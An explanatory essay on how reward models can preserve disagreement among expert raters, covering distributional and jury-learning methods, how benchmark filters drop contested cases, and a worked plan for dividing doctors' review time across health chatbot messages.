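Some reward models preserve disagreement among raters by predicting how a group of them would score a reply. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested two versions. One predicts the mean and variance of the scores, while the other predicts what share of raters would give each score from 1 to 5.

For reply A in the table, the first version should predict a mean of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 1.7. The large standard deviation at least indicates disagreement, but a bell curve with that mean is highest near 3, a score nobody gave. The second version can show one third of the experts at 1 and the rest at 4 and 5. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a newer method, from September, that also allows several peaks. On a dataset with repeated human ratings, its predictions had several peaks more often when the raters disagreed more.

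These models need several scores for the same reply, at least in part of the training data. Choices alone don't contain enough information. In one common formulation, the probability that a rater prefers A depends on the gap between the two means (m) and on the two standard deviations (s):

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the means are 1 point apart and both standard deviations are 1, the formula predicts that 76% of raters will choose A. If the means are 2 points apart and both standard deviations are 2, it also predicts 76%. So a model trained only on choices can't distinguish a small difference that experts agree on from a large one that they dispute.

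*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes adding coarse quality labels, such as whether a reply is acceptable, to fix the scale. It also mentions a 2025 experiment in which a model that predicted means and variances performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so the extra complexity may not improve performance.

It is also unclear whether this would work for doctors. The encouraging results come from general collections of human ratings, and on HealthBench the text of a case barely helped predict whether physicians would disagree.

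The usual kind of training needs a single number as the reward, so even an accurate prediction of the spread has to be reduced to one. Suppose the developer penalises disagreement by subtracting k standard deviations from the mean. Reply A then gets 3.33 − 1.7k and reply B gets 3, so B scores higher when k is above about 0.2. A small change in k can therefore decide whether the model learns to write reply A, which one expert called dangerous.

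### Predicting each rater

Jury learning, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes that decision easier to see. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, explains that the model receives a text and a numerical description of one rater, and learns to predict that rater's vote. The developer then chooses a jury, and the model predicts how each member would vote.

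For mental health replies, a developer could choose a jury of two raters like psychiatrist A, who put safety first, and one like psychiatrist C, who nearly always wanted a reminder that the advice came from an AI. By majority vote, that jury would accept many replies without the reminder. Replacing one A with another C would lead it to reject most such replies. Someone still has to choose the jury, but the choice is written down, and a hospital with different priorities can change it without collecting new ratings.

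The method needs many ratings from each rater and several raters with each outlook, or the model will treat one person's habits as a school of thought. Having 30 psychiatrists each judge 200 replies, at half an hour per reply, would take 3,000 hours. The simulated jurors can also be wrong about cases unlike those in the training data. The real C might waive the reminder for someone who is about to hurt himself, but the simulated C probably wouldn't if the training data included no such case.

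Modelling groups takes less data than modelling individuals. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a model that uses raters' demographic groups. It matched or beat jury learning on datasets covering topics such as politeness, toxicity and safety, and took about half as long to train. But demographic groups seem less useful for professionals, since a psychiatrist's age or gender is unlikely to explain their view about disclaimers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how much they agree with one another, which would suit doctors better.

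In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the organisers of a competition on learning from disagreement concluded that two questions still need more thought: how useful it is to model individuals or groups, and how best to evaluate such models on rating scales.

### Which cases reach the experts

None of these methods can preserve a disagreement about a case that the developer has already thrown out.

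LegalRewardBench kept only clear-cut pairs of answers that a person had confirmed. It favoured tasks with fairly clear criteria and required a reference answer for every question. In each pair, the better answer had to score at least 10% higher than the other and be in the top half overall, and a law student had to agree with the automatic preference. Checking took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each of the 1,331 pairs kept. Only 124 of those pairs involve drafting a legal document.

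Suppose a developer applies similar filters to 1,000 pairs, of which 600 are easy and 400 are hard. The first filter keeps pairs whose scores differ clearly, which is 90% of the easy pairs and 30% of the hard ones, leaving 540 and 120. The second keeps pairs where a lawyer agrees with the automatic preference, which is 95% of the remaining easy pairs but only 60% of the remaining hard ones, leaving 513 and 72. Hard pairs fall from 40% of the collection to 12%. The pairs that remain also appear to have clear answers, although another lawyer would reject the label on four in ten of the hard ones.

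These filters make sense for a benchmark, which needs answers that people can defend. But Claude Opus 4.7's top score of 87% came only from pairs where a machine and a person had already agreed which answer was better. It is weak evidence of how well the model would grade the pairs that the filters removed.

ProMedical uses a different filter, keeping only medical questions that DeepSeek-R1 rated from 5 to 9 on a difficulty scale of 0 to 10. The researchers told the model to consider the range of knowledge required, the number of concepts and the technical terms. "My baby has a fever" contains no technical terms, so this filter might well remove it as too easy, even though a wrong answer could be fatal.

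A better filter would select cases for expert review if they involved possible serious harm, missing facts or conflicting aims. It would still miss some contested cases, because they are hard to recognise in advance. Experts should therefore also review a random sample of the cases it does not select.

Experts' work on difficult cases can also help with other cases. Lyu and colleagues worked with physicians to condense their rubrics into 119 reusable principles, sorted by matters such as urgency and missing information. A model trained with rubrics generated from these principles did about as well as one trained with the physicians' own revised rubrics for the same questions (51.1 against 51.0 on HealthBench). Adding 16,872 new questions, which physicians did not review individually, raised the score to 52.9.

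### A plan for 10,000 messages

Suppose a developer has 10,000 messages from patients to a health chatbot, two possible replies to each, and about 2,000 hours of doctors' time. Having three doctors judge every pair would take 15,000 hours. The developer could divide the work like this:

| Kind of case | Example | Who decides | Messages | Doctors' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact settles it | A three-week-old baby with a fever | Written rule | 1,500 | 40 |
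| A reference answer exists | Whether two common medicines are safe together | Automated grader | 5,000 | 100 |
| An essential fact is missing | Chest pain, with no age or history | Automated grader with the doctors' list of questions | 2,500 | 100 |
| Aims conflict | The 24-year-old with three normal work-ups | Panel of three doctors | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Random check of the first three kinds | | One doctor | 600 of those above | 300 |

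The total is 2,040 hours. The numbers are invented, except the half hour per comparison for the panel and the random check, which comes from ProMedical.

For the first kind of case, doctors spend 40 hours writing rules and testing them on old messages. A reply that breaks a rule loses, whatever its other merits. Software still has to recognise the baby's age and check that the reply sends the parent to hospital, but both tasks are much easier than judging the whole reply.

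For the second kind, two doctors each judge the same 300 replies, spending ten minutes on each. The developer compares the grader with the doctors on each criterion and stops using the grader for any criterion on which it does badly. An overall figure isn't enough because agreement can vary widely between criteria. When Franzone and colleagues compared four graders on legal answers, the graders agreed almost perfectly on whether a response attempted an answer (kappa = 0.998), but much less on whether the legal passages supported it (kappa = 0.379). The second figure is low partly because most answers were fully supported, but it still suggests that a lawyer should check whether the passages support the answer.

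For the third kind, the developer sorts the messages into 50 common complaints, and two doctors each spend an hour per complaint listing the facts they would need. The grader then checks whether a reply asks for those facts and says what to do if the symptoms get worse in the meantime.

The panel reviews cases where the facts are known but the aims conflict. For the 24-year-old with chest discomfort, three doctors separately fill in the form described earlier. Suppose two prefer the reply that arranges a follow-up appointment, and the third prefers the one that urges emergency care because the message doesn't say whether the pain is new. The case should include that fact, so the developer adds that the pain feels the same as before and asks all three again.

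If the third doctor now agrees with the others, the developer has two useful training examples, one with the missing fact and one without. If she still prefers emergency care because she thinks any risk of a missed heart attack outweighs another wasted night, the developer records the two-to-one vote and what each doctor was aiming for. The developer also needs to decide, before anyone sees the votes, what the model should learn from split votes. One option is to train on the majority vote unless a second doctor confirms a risk of serious harm.

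The same division works for contracts. A rule can cover a filing deadline, and a grader can check whether a draft includes every term on an agreed list. If nobody has said which side of the indemnification clause the client is on, the right reply is to ask. Lawyers on a panel can disagree about how hard to push for a cap on losses, but the client should decide how much risk to accept.

A language model would probably do the initial sorting, and it will sometimes wrongly send a contested case to a rule or a grader. A doctor therefore judges a random sample of 200 cases of each of the first three kinds without seeing how the software sorted or graded them. If she finds no serious error among the 200 from the automated grader, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 75 of the 5,000 messages. If she finds one, the developer should send similar cases to the panel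 until someone works out what went wrong.
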